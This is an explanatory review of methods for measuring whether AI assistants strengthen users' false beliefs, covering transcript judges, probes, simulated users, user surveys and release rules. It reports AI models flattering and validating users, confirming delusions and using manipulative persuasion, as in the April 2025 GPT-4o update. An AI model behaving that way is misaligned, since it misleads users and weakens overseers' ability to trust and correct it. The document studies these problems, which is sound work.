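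Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, with kappas of 0.079 to 0.178. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did best. The models agreed with one another far more than with the posters, which suggests that they make similar errors. Averaging several models' judgments would therefore not remove most of their errors.

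The models and the posters both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But posters were more likely to mark replies that brought in new material, while the models were more likely to predict a change of mind when a reply stayed close to the wording of the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion changed the poster's mind 42% of the time, but the models predicted this only 24% of the time. That comparison rests on about 60 replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

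The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. Each model did the task once in the role of the poster and once as an outside observer, and all eight missed more of the successful replies as observers. The table shows the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with percentages calculated from its error rates.

| Role in the prompt | Successful replies missed | Unsuccessful replies judged successful | All replies judged successful |
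|---|---|---|---|
| The poster | 16% | 75% | 80% |
| An outside observer | 76% | 17% | 20% |

The correct figure for the last column is 50%. A company using this model to estimate how often its assistant changes people's minds could quadruple the estimate by rewriting the prompt.

Delta marks are also an imperfect measure of belief change. Someone may change their mind without giving a delta, or give one for a small concession. Chen and colleagues counted only deltas given directly to a first reply, so some replies counted as unsuccessful may have worked after further discussion. Posters on this forum have also invited disagreement, whereas Colin was looking for a drug that worked. A delta records only that a view changed, so a reply that made a poster surer of their original view would count as a failure to persuade.

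### Predicting how far a rating moved

Because the detectors did so badly, Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict the belief shift directly. Each model received the conversation, the exact belief statement and the person's starting rating. It had to explain in a few sentences how the conversation had probably affected the person, then predict their final rating. The predicted shift is the predicted final rating minus the starting rating.

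| Predictor | Correlation with the actual shift | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| "No change" for everyone | – | 15.7 | about 22.6 | – |

The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors. The bias is the average predicted shift minus the average actual shift, so Llama overestimated the average rise in ratings by 2.8 points. The last row follows from the average size (15.7 points) and standard deviation (22.4) of the actual shifts, and isn't part of the study's own comparison.

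A correlation of 0.46 means that GPT-4o's predictions account for about a fifth of the variance in belief shifts (0.46² ≈ 0.21). This reduces the typical error only from about 22 points to 20. If random slider movements add noise with a standard deviation of 7 points to each rating, as in the earlier example, they account for another fifth of the variance. The remaining three-fifths would be real changes that GPT-4o failed to predict.

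Assuming that nobody changed their mind gave about the same average error as DeepSeek's predictions, and a lower error than Gemini's or Llama's. Many people hardly changed their minds, so a model that predicts a moderate shift for them is often wrong. Giving the models each person's age, income, personality scores and other details made little difference, except that it modestly improved DeepSeek's predictions.

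A company may care less about each user's shift than about the average shift across thousands of chats. Averaging removes most of the random error but not the bias. In the study, the average shift was only about 3 points once rises and falls offset each other, so Llama's bias was almost as large as the shift itself. Comparing two assistants would cancel the bias only if it were the same for both. Llama overestimated shifts more when the chatbot had a harmful aim than when it had a beneficial one, so its bias could make two assistants look different when their effects were the same.

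All four models are now old, and newer ones may predict better. A company could also correct a judge's average with survey answers from a sample of users.

### What the starting rating gives away

Shen and colleagues conclude that the content of a conversation carries a meaningful signal about belief change. But the models also had the starting rating, which can predict a shift even without a conversation, because high ratings have little room to rise and extreme ratings tend to regress towards the mean.

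The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the ratings are equally spread out before and after the chat. If people moved up and down regardless of where they started, the ratings would become more spread out. To keep the spread constant, high ratings must tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the algebra gives:

**correlation between starting rating and shift = −(standard deviation of shifts) / (2 × standard deviation of ratings)**

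The shifts in PUPPET had a standard deviation of 22.4. If the ratings had a standard deviation between 25 and 30 both before and after the conversation, which is plausible on a 100-point slider, the correlation between initial rating and shift would be between −0.45 and −0.37. A rule that ignored the conversation and predicted that high ratings fall and low ones rise would then have a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45 with the actual shifts, close to the 0.38 to 0.46 of the four models' predictions.

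The models may still have learned something from the conversations. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful aim and a profile of the user. Each of the four models did worst when the chatbot had a beneficial aim and a profile, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. Chance may explain some of this difference, but there is no obvious reason for it if the models relied only on starting ratings. The study reports no prediction from the starting rating alone, so its results don't show how much reading the transcript added.

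The dataset is public, so researchers could run the comparison without collecting new data. They could fit a simple rule to the starting rating and the belief statement, then add the judge's prediction and measure how much the error falls for people whose data they hadn't used to fit the rule. The rule should include the statement because the statement accounted for 23% of the variance in starting ratings, and people's ratings may drift back towards what is usual for that statement. Researchers could also give the judge the transcript of a different person who discussed the same statement. If the judge does just as well, it isn't using what the person wrote.

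A judge working on ordinary chats would have neither the starting rating nor the statement. In Colin's case, it would have to infer that the belief was "antibiotics shorten a cold", which the assistant never discussed, and guess that he began at 65%. The same models would therefore probably do worse on real traffic than they did in PUPPET. The PUPPET results also provide little evidence about entrenchment, because many of the statements have no clear right answer and no condition tested an assistant that simply agreed with people.

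### Users who agree and say little

Suppose Peter, who is already 95% sure that antibiotics shorten colds, asks the same question as Colin, gets the same answer and thanks the assistant. Their transcripts are identical, but Colin's belief has risen by 30 points and Peter's hasn't changed. A judge has to give both the same prediction. If it predicts a rise of 15 points, it is wrong by 15 points for each of them. A better model can't fix this, because the transcripts don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

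Resistance is easier to see in a transcript. In the study of tactic disclosures, researchers coded all 1,927 messages from the group that received a disclosure, including those sent before it appeared. People went along with the chatbot without objecting in 40.5% of messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along more often also moved further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28), while those who expressed disbelief or discomfort moved less.

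That correlation accounts for about 8% of the variance, and it comes from a chatbot that was trying to move people toward views they might resist. If someone doesn't object to such a chatbot, they may have accepted its argument. A sycophantic assistant gives people nothing to object to, so the lack of an objection is much weaker evidence that their beliefs have changed.

More frequent ratings could show what happens during a conversation in which the user says little. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from a persuasive chatbot. Of 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 changed theirs substantially, mostly early on, and then moved partway back. Ratings like these would let researchers test whether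 a judge can find the message that changed someone's mind. But as Moore and colleagues note, asking the same question repeatedly may encourage people to stick to their answers.

### Reading persuasion from inside a model

Running a large model on every message of every chat is expensive. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tested a cheaper method called a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has extracted so far. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

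***p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))**

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training finds the weights that best separate examples of successful and unsuccessful persuasion. The language model doesn't change, so running the probe on a conversation the model has already processed takes almost no extra compute.

Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 100 conversations in which persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as it processed these conversations, and applied the probe after each turn of new ones. On a different set of model-written conversations, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly just before the end, when the simulated users usually gave their decision.

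They also tested the probe on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. It worked best around the middle of the conversation, when people typically said whether they would give, and worse when the rest was included. In one conversation, the score dropped sharply when the person refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" because the probe scored politeness as persuasion. Colin's thank you might raise the score in the same way.

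These results concern decisions that people mostly stated in the conversation. The probe was tested against whether people donated or against another model's labels, and nobody compared it with ratings of belief. GPT-4.1 also wrote some of the unsuccessful conversations to balance the test set, so the probe may have benefited from differences in style. A probe could find stated decisions in millions of chats with little computation, but the activations depend only on the text, so it can't distinguish Colin from Peter any better than a transcript judge can.

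### What simulated users can replace

A researcher can ask simulated users for a rating at any time, but this avoids the problem only if simulated users change their minds as people do. A company could create thousands of simulated Colins, each 65% sure about antibiotics, and see how sure they are after talking to a new assistant.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether models can simulate how individual people change their views. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three comments from ChangeMyView and rated their view again on a five-point scale. Six models then simulated each participant from that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view.

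When given the real starting view, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in their final views. Without it, all six showed significant bias, and the demographic and personality details didn't make up for it. Even with the real starting view, the models changed their views more often than people did, but by less, and chose the neutral option too often. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. In a longer simulation, each round starts from the previous round's simulated views, so these errors can build up.

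Moore and colleagues found that simulated users can also be too easy to persuade. They compared five recent models with a crude persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. The crude persuader ranked second out of six when an ordinary language model played the user, and first when the researchers gave the simulated user a description of how its beliefs were connected.

It came last with a third kind of simulated user, which stores its beliefs as explicit probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. A language model scored this version's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary simulated user's. But a convincing transcript doesn't guarantee realistic belief shifts. The three kinds of simulated user were almost equally accurate at predicting the final beliefs of people who had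 started with similar beliefs. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs predicted them about as well.

Simulated users are more useful for studying what the assistant does. Naveed and Fain had one press repeatedly for a wrong answer, and they could score the assistant's replies without knowing what the simulated user believed. Researchers still need some real conversations for comparison. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with people, probably because the simulated users behaved differently.

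Researchers still need human participants to compare how far two assistants shift beliefs, because results can depend on the simulator. Among the persuaders that Moore and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive with the rule-based simulated user than with the other two simulated users. If a company released the assistant that moved its simulated users least, it might choose a different assistant after changing the simulator.

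## Monitoring an assistant in everyday use

A company can check whether its assistant entrenches users' mistakes by searching transcripts for warning signs or by asking some users what they believe. Sharma and colleagues took the first approach in their January 2026 study of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

### From 1.5 million chats to a percentage

The researchers drew a random sample from one week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they left the reading to language models and worked in four steps:

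1. Screening: Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded chats with no bearing on the study, such as purely technical ones, and chats in which the user meant harm. It kept 110,233, about 7% of the sample.
2. Rating: Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining chat as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.
3. Summaries: Opus wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done.
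4. Clustering: software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of quotations. The researchers read these summaries and not the chats.

The scale closest to entrenchment rates the potential for reality distortion, meaning that the chat could lead the user to believe something false. The rating is mild if the assistant lets a minor error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes things up. Two more scales cover moral judgements and personal decisions that users leave to the assistant. The other four describe circumstances that may make harm more likely, such as emotional distress.

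The potential for reality distortion was severe in 0.076% of chats, or about one in 1,300. An assistant with 100 million chats a day would have about 76,000 of these. In chats rated moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. It found such signs in 0.048% of all chats. That figure includes chats rated moderate, which were several times as common as severe ones, so it doesn't show that most severe chats ended in a false belief.

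The assistant usually created the potential for distortion by validating what the user already thought. The next most common cause was false precision, such as an exact figure for something nobody could know. The assistant rarely invented facts. Most users sought the validation and built on it, and the distortion tended to grow as the chat went on. It most often concerned what somebody else thought or felt, which a user can rarely check.

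Rates differed greatly between topics. About 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all chats. An average over all chats is therefore a poor guide to the rate among people who come for personal advice.

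Colin's chat would probably not have counted as "severe", because the assistant neither agreed that antibiotics shorten colds nor made anything up. Opus might have rated it "moderate" because the assistant didn't challenge his misconception, or "none" because everything the assistant said was accurate.

### How accurate the ratings are

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 chats on all seven scales (350 labels). Opus chose the same level as the person for 74% of the labels and was within one level for 96%. The 96% is easier to reach than it looks, because the scales have only four levels and a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

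The researchers also picked extra chats that looked severe, since 50 random ones would probably have included none. The check therefore shows that Opus can broadly tell serious cases from harmless ones. It doesn't show how often Opus rates an ordinary chat as severe, and when real cases are this rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate matters:

**true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)**

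The false-alarm rate here is the share of harmless chats that the judge flags. It can't be much above 0.076%, because Opus flagged only 0.076% of all chats. But if it were 0.05% and the pipeline caught 90% of real cases, the true rate would be 0.029%, less than half the published figure. To rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, people would have to read about 6,000 harmless chats and find that Opus had flagged none of them.

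The screening step, by contrast, lowers the figures. In a test on 5,000 chats, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### Why most alarms would be false

An analyst can correct an overall rate for known errors, but that doesn't help a company find the particular chats in which something went wrong. Suppose 0.076% of chats are severe, and a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). The table shows the expected results for a million chats.

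| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 684 | 76 | 760 |
| Not severe | 9,992 | 989,248 | 999,240 |
| Total | 10,676 | 989,324 | 1,000,000 |

Only 684 of the 10,676 alarms, about 6%, are right. The classifier is good, but there are so many harmless chats that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. For half of the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.93%. Even 90% sensitivity is optimistic, because transcript judges have predicted belief shifts poorly.

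Running a second classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity on the flagged chats would raise the share of correct alarms to 86% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But language models tend to make similar mistakes, as they did in the test on ChangeMyView replies. Human reviewers would be more independent, but they would have to read more than 10,000 private chats for every million.

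The company could also monitor only the kinds of chats where problems are common. About 5% of health chats had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, so 83% of the same classifier's alarms in those chats would be correct. Most of those alarms would concern milder problems, though.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to a flag. If a flag only prompts the assistant to add a source or mention the other side, 94 unnecessary additions for every 6 useful ones may be acceptable. Restricting someone's account on the same evidence would be hard to justify.

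### What a single chat leaves out

A rating of potential mostly describes what the assistant did, and doesn't show what the user believed beforehand. The signs of adoption are closer to evidence of a belief shift, but someone who was already convinced may also write "you've opened my eyes". The researchers had only a handful of clear examples for refining this part of the pipeline.

Sharma and colleagues think their adoption rate is probably a lower bound, because people can adopt a false belief without saying so. Most users say very little. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from the year to June 2026. Only 19% of the conversations about politics contained any reaction to the chatbot's answer. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and cited another source in 0.36%. In 80% of disputes, users relied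 on an opinion they already had instead of looking for evidence.

A rough calculation shows how many cases could be missed because users stay silent. Suppose users react in 19% of all chats, and those who stay silent adopt distorted beliefs as often as those who react. An observed rate of 0.048% would then mean a true rate of about 0.25%. The true rate could be well above or below this, because nobody knows whether silent users are as easily misled, and Claude users may react more or less often than the Rutgers panel.

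Looking at one chat at a time also misses beliefs that develop over weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. A chat that raises someone's confidence by one point would look harmless, and random slider movements would hide the change. Thirty such chats could add up to a shift as large as Colin's.

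### A rise that nobody can pin on a model

To look for a trend, the researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 older chats, from late 2024 to late 2025. They used chats that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

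The new models may not be the cause of the rise, which continued over several months instead of coming in one jump at the release. Other things changed at the same time. More of the later chats were about personal subjects, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The people giving feedback may have changed too. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people have a reason to report one, so chats about personal troubles make up more of the remaining feedback.

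Users may also have begun to reveal more. In *Tailored to you*, people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and volunteered more about themselves. A judge has more to flag when users disclose more, even if the assistant behaves as before. To separate these explanations, a company would have to run the old and new models at the same time and assign users to them at random.

### When users approve of being misled

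Among the chats that users rated, those judged to have moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average chat. Approval was also above average in chats where users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, probably because users often expressed regret in those chats.

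This difference makes sense because people notice when a message they sent has ruined a friendship, but someone who has picked up a false belief thinks they have learned something. Complaints can therefore help a company find advice that turned out badly, but they are unlikely to reveal entrenched false beliefs. A company that chose a version of its assistant by user approval alone might even choose the one that entrenches more of these beliefs.

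The evidence is limited because users choose whether to rate a chat, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

User approval misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. A small group of users tried the new version before launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

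OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with Colin's case, because his cold will have cleared up by the time anyone asks him and he will probably be satisfied.

Surveys that ask for people's impressions have the same weakness. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, so their ratings can hardly distinguish good chatbot answers from bad ones. In a poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of American users said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot. That figure can't include anyone who was influenced without noticing, and it may include people who felt manipulated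 but weren't.

### Asking a random sample of users

A company can learn more by asking users what they believe. For example, it could take a random sample of users whose first message mentions a cold and ask them, "How likely is it that antibiotics shorten a cold?" They would answer with a slider or a "don't know" button.

Asking the same person before and after the chat would measure how much their belief shifted, but the first question might make them suspicious of the answer they are about to read. The company could avoid this by asking each person only once, a random half before the assistant's first reply and the other half at the end, and comparing the two averages. Being asked early might still affect the rest of a person's chat, but this can't distort the results, because that person has already given their only rating.

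This design can show whether confident errors became more common, but not which users grew more confident in an error they already believed. If 10% of users are at least 90% sure of the false statement before the chat and 15% are after it, the chats have probably made some people very sure of a mistake. Some of them may have had no view beforehand. To separate new errors from entrenched ones, the company would need at least some users to rate the statement both before and after the chat.

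Two projects show that a company can question its users on a large scale, though neither measured belief shifts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a pop-up that asked ChatGPT users 11 questions about their relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, which the researchers linked to automated ratings of the same people's chats. For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited its users to talk to an AI interviewer. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on these interviews, which came from 159 countries and were held in 70 languages.

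Getting answers from a representative group is harder. The survey pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although the study was mainly about a voice feature that was at first available only on phones. The researchers compared survey answers with chats for only about 400 users, because they needed people who had answered the survey and chatted mostly in English.

Non-response can also distort the result. Suppose 10% of the selected users answer, and confidence in a false statement is 6 points higher among those asked at the end. The average effect on all selected users would be 0.6 points if the chats had no effect on the other 90%, but more than 6 points if the people who ignored the question were the most easily convinced. Weighting the answers by age or amount of use helps only if people with the same age and usage are affected equally.

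An agreeable assistant may also leave people in a better mood and more willing to answer a question at the end of a conversation. The company should therefore ask for permission before randomly assigning when each person sees the question, then report how many people in each half of the participants answered.

### Comparing versions at random

If a company randomly assigns half its users to one version of its assistant and half to another, similar people use both versions in the same weeks. This removes the main difficulties with the trend in the Claude data. It also needs no control conversation about cats and dogs, because the two versions are compared with each other. The result shows which version entrenches more errors, but not whether users would have been better off without either.

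OpenAI's test before the April 2025 launch was a comparison of this kind, but its outcomes were poorly chosen. They included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI later said the tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. Asking a belief question at the end of a random sample of chats would have provided a more relevant outcome, though detecting small differences this way takes many answers.

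Everyone in such a test leaves a log, so non-response is a problem only for the belief questions. Users who receive no questions have no reason to behave differently than usual. But a comparison over a few days will miss slow changes, so the company would have to keep people on the same version for weeks. Users may still switch to another company's assistant, which would make the two groups more alike.

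To measure the effect of using an assistant at all, researchers have to get some people to stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI.

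The same design could test beliefs if researchers asked about common misconceptions at the start and end. The design covers only people willing to go without AI for two weeks, and participants know which group they are in. The result also depends on what the group without AI does instead. Zhao and colleagues found that people turned to others for help, so a study of beliefs would partly compare asking Claude or ChatGPT with asking other people.

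### Following the same people for months

A panel is a group of people whom researchers question repeatedly. Researchers can use a panel to detect changes in belief that build up over many chats, and if they also have the chats, they can see what came before each change.

The newest example is Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of Claude users published on 2 December. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March, followed up with 624 of them in September, and matched their answers with usage data. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Researchers can't mark these ratings as true or false, but the same survey could have included a few questions about beliefs they can check.

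The follow-up covered 624 people, 28% of the original group. A result from September describes only those people, who may have been keener on Claude or more patient than the rest. Paying participants doesn't solve the problem. In a 28-day experiment that Phang and colleagues describe, 2,539 people signed up and 981 finished, although each stood to receive $100 for completing it.

People also change because researchers study them. Someone who rates the same statement about antibiotics every month may look up the answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may also use a chatbot differently when they know their chats are being logged. Researchers can rotate the statements so that nobody sees the same one often, and recruit a new group near the end of the study. If the new group's beliefs differ from those of long-term participants with similar habits, the repeated questions may have had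 an effect.

Even a complete panel doesn't show what caused a change. *Tailored to you* found that closeness and disclosure rose together, but it doesn't establish whether one led to the other. It suggests models that test whether an earlier change in one predicts a later change in the other. For beliefs, this would mean testing whether the assistant's agreement in March predicts greater confidence in April, controlling for confidence in March. Something outside the chats could still cause both, such as a friend who keeps recommending antibiotics. Randomly assigning panel members to different versions of the assistant would deal with that.

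Some panels collect chats without relying on the company behind the assistant. Members of the Rutgers panel agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations, so researchers could add monthly belief questions to a year of transcripts. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a privacy-protecting tool that 52 people used to donate 140,000 of their prompts. Many hadn't realised how often they left personal judgements to AI, and were unhappy when they saw the analysis. This is evidence that people's memories of their own use are unreliable. It also means researchers who show participants their results midway through a panel may change the behaviour they are studying.

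### Consent and the privacy of beliefs

Someone who asks an assistant about antibiotics hasn't agreed to take part in a study of their beliefs. Phang and colleagues argue that companies should inform users of any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and let them opt in. The case for asking consent is at least as strong when an experiment may leave some people more convinced of something false. But users who opt in will differ from those who don't, and fully explaining the purpose could make participants more guarded. A company could say truthfully that it is studying how people use and judge information, and give the details afterwards.

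The company also has to decide what to do when it learns that someone is wrong. If Colin reports being 95% sure that antibiotics shorten colds, the company shouldn't leave him with that belief for six months to see whether it lasts. In a short study, it can correct him after his final rating. In a long panel, it should either study only harmless misconceptions or correct people early and measure how well the correction holds.

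The ratings are sensitive. Political opinions, religious beliefs and health information have special protection under European data protection law, and a record of which falsehoods a person finds convincing would be valuable to a fraudster or a campaign. A company should therefore store ratings apart from people's names, keep them only briefly and never use them to personalise replies or advertising.

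For a yes-or-no question, it doesn't need to know anyone's true answer. In an old survey technique called randomised response, the user's device sends the true answer with probability *p* and otherwise sends "yes" or "no" at random:

**share of "yes" received = *p* × true share + (1 − *p*) / 2**

If *p* is 0.5 and the company receives 40% "yes", the true share is 30%. Any single "yes" may have been random. This randomness makes the estimate noisier, so with *p* at 0.5 the company needs at least four times as many answers for the same precision. The technique suits the design in which each person answers once, because that design compares only group averages. It works poorly for a panel, which is meant to follow individuals.

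### The methods compared

In the table, silent agreement means that a user becomes surer without showing it in the chat, as Colin did.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Validity as a measure of belief change | Detects silent agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after probe with a control conversation | From about $1 for a short chat | Volunteers on chosen topics | High for immediate change | Yes |
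| Confidence elicitation | As for a probe, plus any bonus | Volunteers on chosen topics | High, unless the payment rule confuses people | Yes |
| Think-aloud protocol | About $20 an hour per person, plus coding | Usually a few dozen people | Good for how a belief changed, poor for how much | Sometimes, if the person voices it |
| Behavioural proxy | Very low if the product logs it | All users, for logged actions | Weak, because actions have other causes | Rarely |
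| Transcript judge | Very low per chat | Every chat | Weak for shifts, better for what the assistant did | No |
| Thumbs and complaints | Almost nothing | People who choose to respond | Misleading, since approval can rise with false beliefs | No |
| Belief question in the product | Low per answer | A random sample, minus those who ignore it | Good for averages if enough people answer | Yes, in groups |
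| Random assignment to versions, with belief questions | Moderate, because it needs many users | Users of both versions who answer | High for differences between versions | Yes, in groups |
| Panel with belief questions | High, up to $100 per person for a month | Volunteers who stay | Good for slow change, weak on causes without random assignment | Yes |

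## Deciding when to flag a model

Any assistant with millions of users will leave some of them more confident in a false belief, so a single bad chat is a poor reason to hold a model back. The company should flag a model if it strengthens false beliefs more often than a reasonable alternative, usually the version it would replace. The company should choose its evidence and the limit for flagging a model before it sees the results, because it will be tempted to explain away any that would delay a launch.

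### When good numbers outweighed testers' doubts

OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy when it prepared the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Automated tests generally looked good and trial users reacted favourably, but some expert testers had doubts. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the test results and user reactions, and now calls that the wrong decision.

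The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Even if someone had measured users' beliefs, a bad result would have had no agreed consequence.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have made the model sycophantic. A company therefore has to test the exact version it plans to release. It should also test with memory switched on, because OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse. Study participants with new accounts have no history for the model to use.

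OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The quick reversal limited the harm, but OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a rollout completed in two days leaves few people on the old version for comparison.

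OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user data look good. This would give doubts like those of April 2025 more weight. But OpenAI's account includes no measurement of what users believed, so nobody knows whether the update strengthened any of their mistaken beliefs.

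### A procedure for judging a model

The procedure below combines methods from the studies described so far. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the questions. The company collects common misconceptions with settled answers, such as "antibiotics shorten a cold". It adds some true statements that people often doubt, so that an assistant can't pass by making users less sure of everything.
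2. Write down the rule. The company decides which result will count, how much worse than the current version is too much, and who can stop the release.
3. Test before release. It randomly assigns people who hold one of the misconceptions to the new version, the current version or a control conversation, and runs the entrenchment test. Both versions have their ordinary instructions and nobody tells them to persuade.
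4. Release in stages. A random share of users stays on the old version for several weeks, and the company asks a sample of both groups what they believe.
5. Compare the versions and apply the rule.

Before paying any participants, the company can test the assistant's behavior. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compares how often successive models attempt persuasion when asked to. In August 2025, even the model with the lowest rate made an attempt in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. The later GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on these topics, while Google's Gemini got worse. Such tests are good at catching a new model that behaves obviously worse than the last one, but they don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

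Suppose the company allows the new version to move mistaken users at most 2 points further towards their error than the current one does. The invented intervals below show how to apply that limit.

| 95% interval for the extra shift towards the error | Decision |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to 1.4 | Release, because the study rules out a difference of 2 points |
| −1.5 to 3.5 | Collect more data, because the study can't tell |
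| 0.3 to 3.1 | Review, because the new version is worse and may exceed the limit |
| 2.4 to 4.8 | Hold the release |

If "no significant difference" were enough to pass, a company could pass by running a tiny study.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If each of five updates moved users 1.5 points further towards their errors, every update could pass a 2-point limit even though the total shift was 7.5 points. The company should keep an older version as a fixed reference, or check that the gap from the control conversation isn't growing.

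The limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and it can't be derived from statistics. Even an average shift of 1 point could mean that one mistaken user in 30 moved by 30 points, as Colin did, and the rest didn't move at all. Among a million mistaken users, about 33,000 would have moved that far.

### How many people the comparison needs

The number of people needed for each version depends on how much shifts vary from person to person (their standard deviation, *s*) and on the smallest difference the company wants to detect (*d*):

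**people per version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²**

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shifts in the PUPPET conversations had a standard deviation of about 22 points. The costs below assume $1.10 per person, the amount Batista and Griffiths paid for a session of about five minutes.

| Difference to detect | People per version | Payments for two versions |
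|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | $700 |
| 3 points | 850 | $1,900 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | $4,200 |
| 1 point | 7,600 | $17,000 |
| 0.5 points | 30,000 | $67,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people. The same sample sizes apply when the company wants to rule out a difference. If two versions are equally good, 7,600 people on each give an 80% chance that the whole interval for the difference will lie below 1 point.

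If people's first ratings have a correlation of about −0.4 with the shifts, as estimated earlier for PUPPET, adjusting for those ratings would cut the sample needed for a 1-point difference by 16%, to about 6,400. A control group, the correction step and longer conversations would all add to the cost, but the study would still be cheap for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

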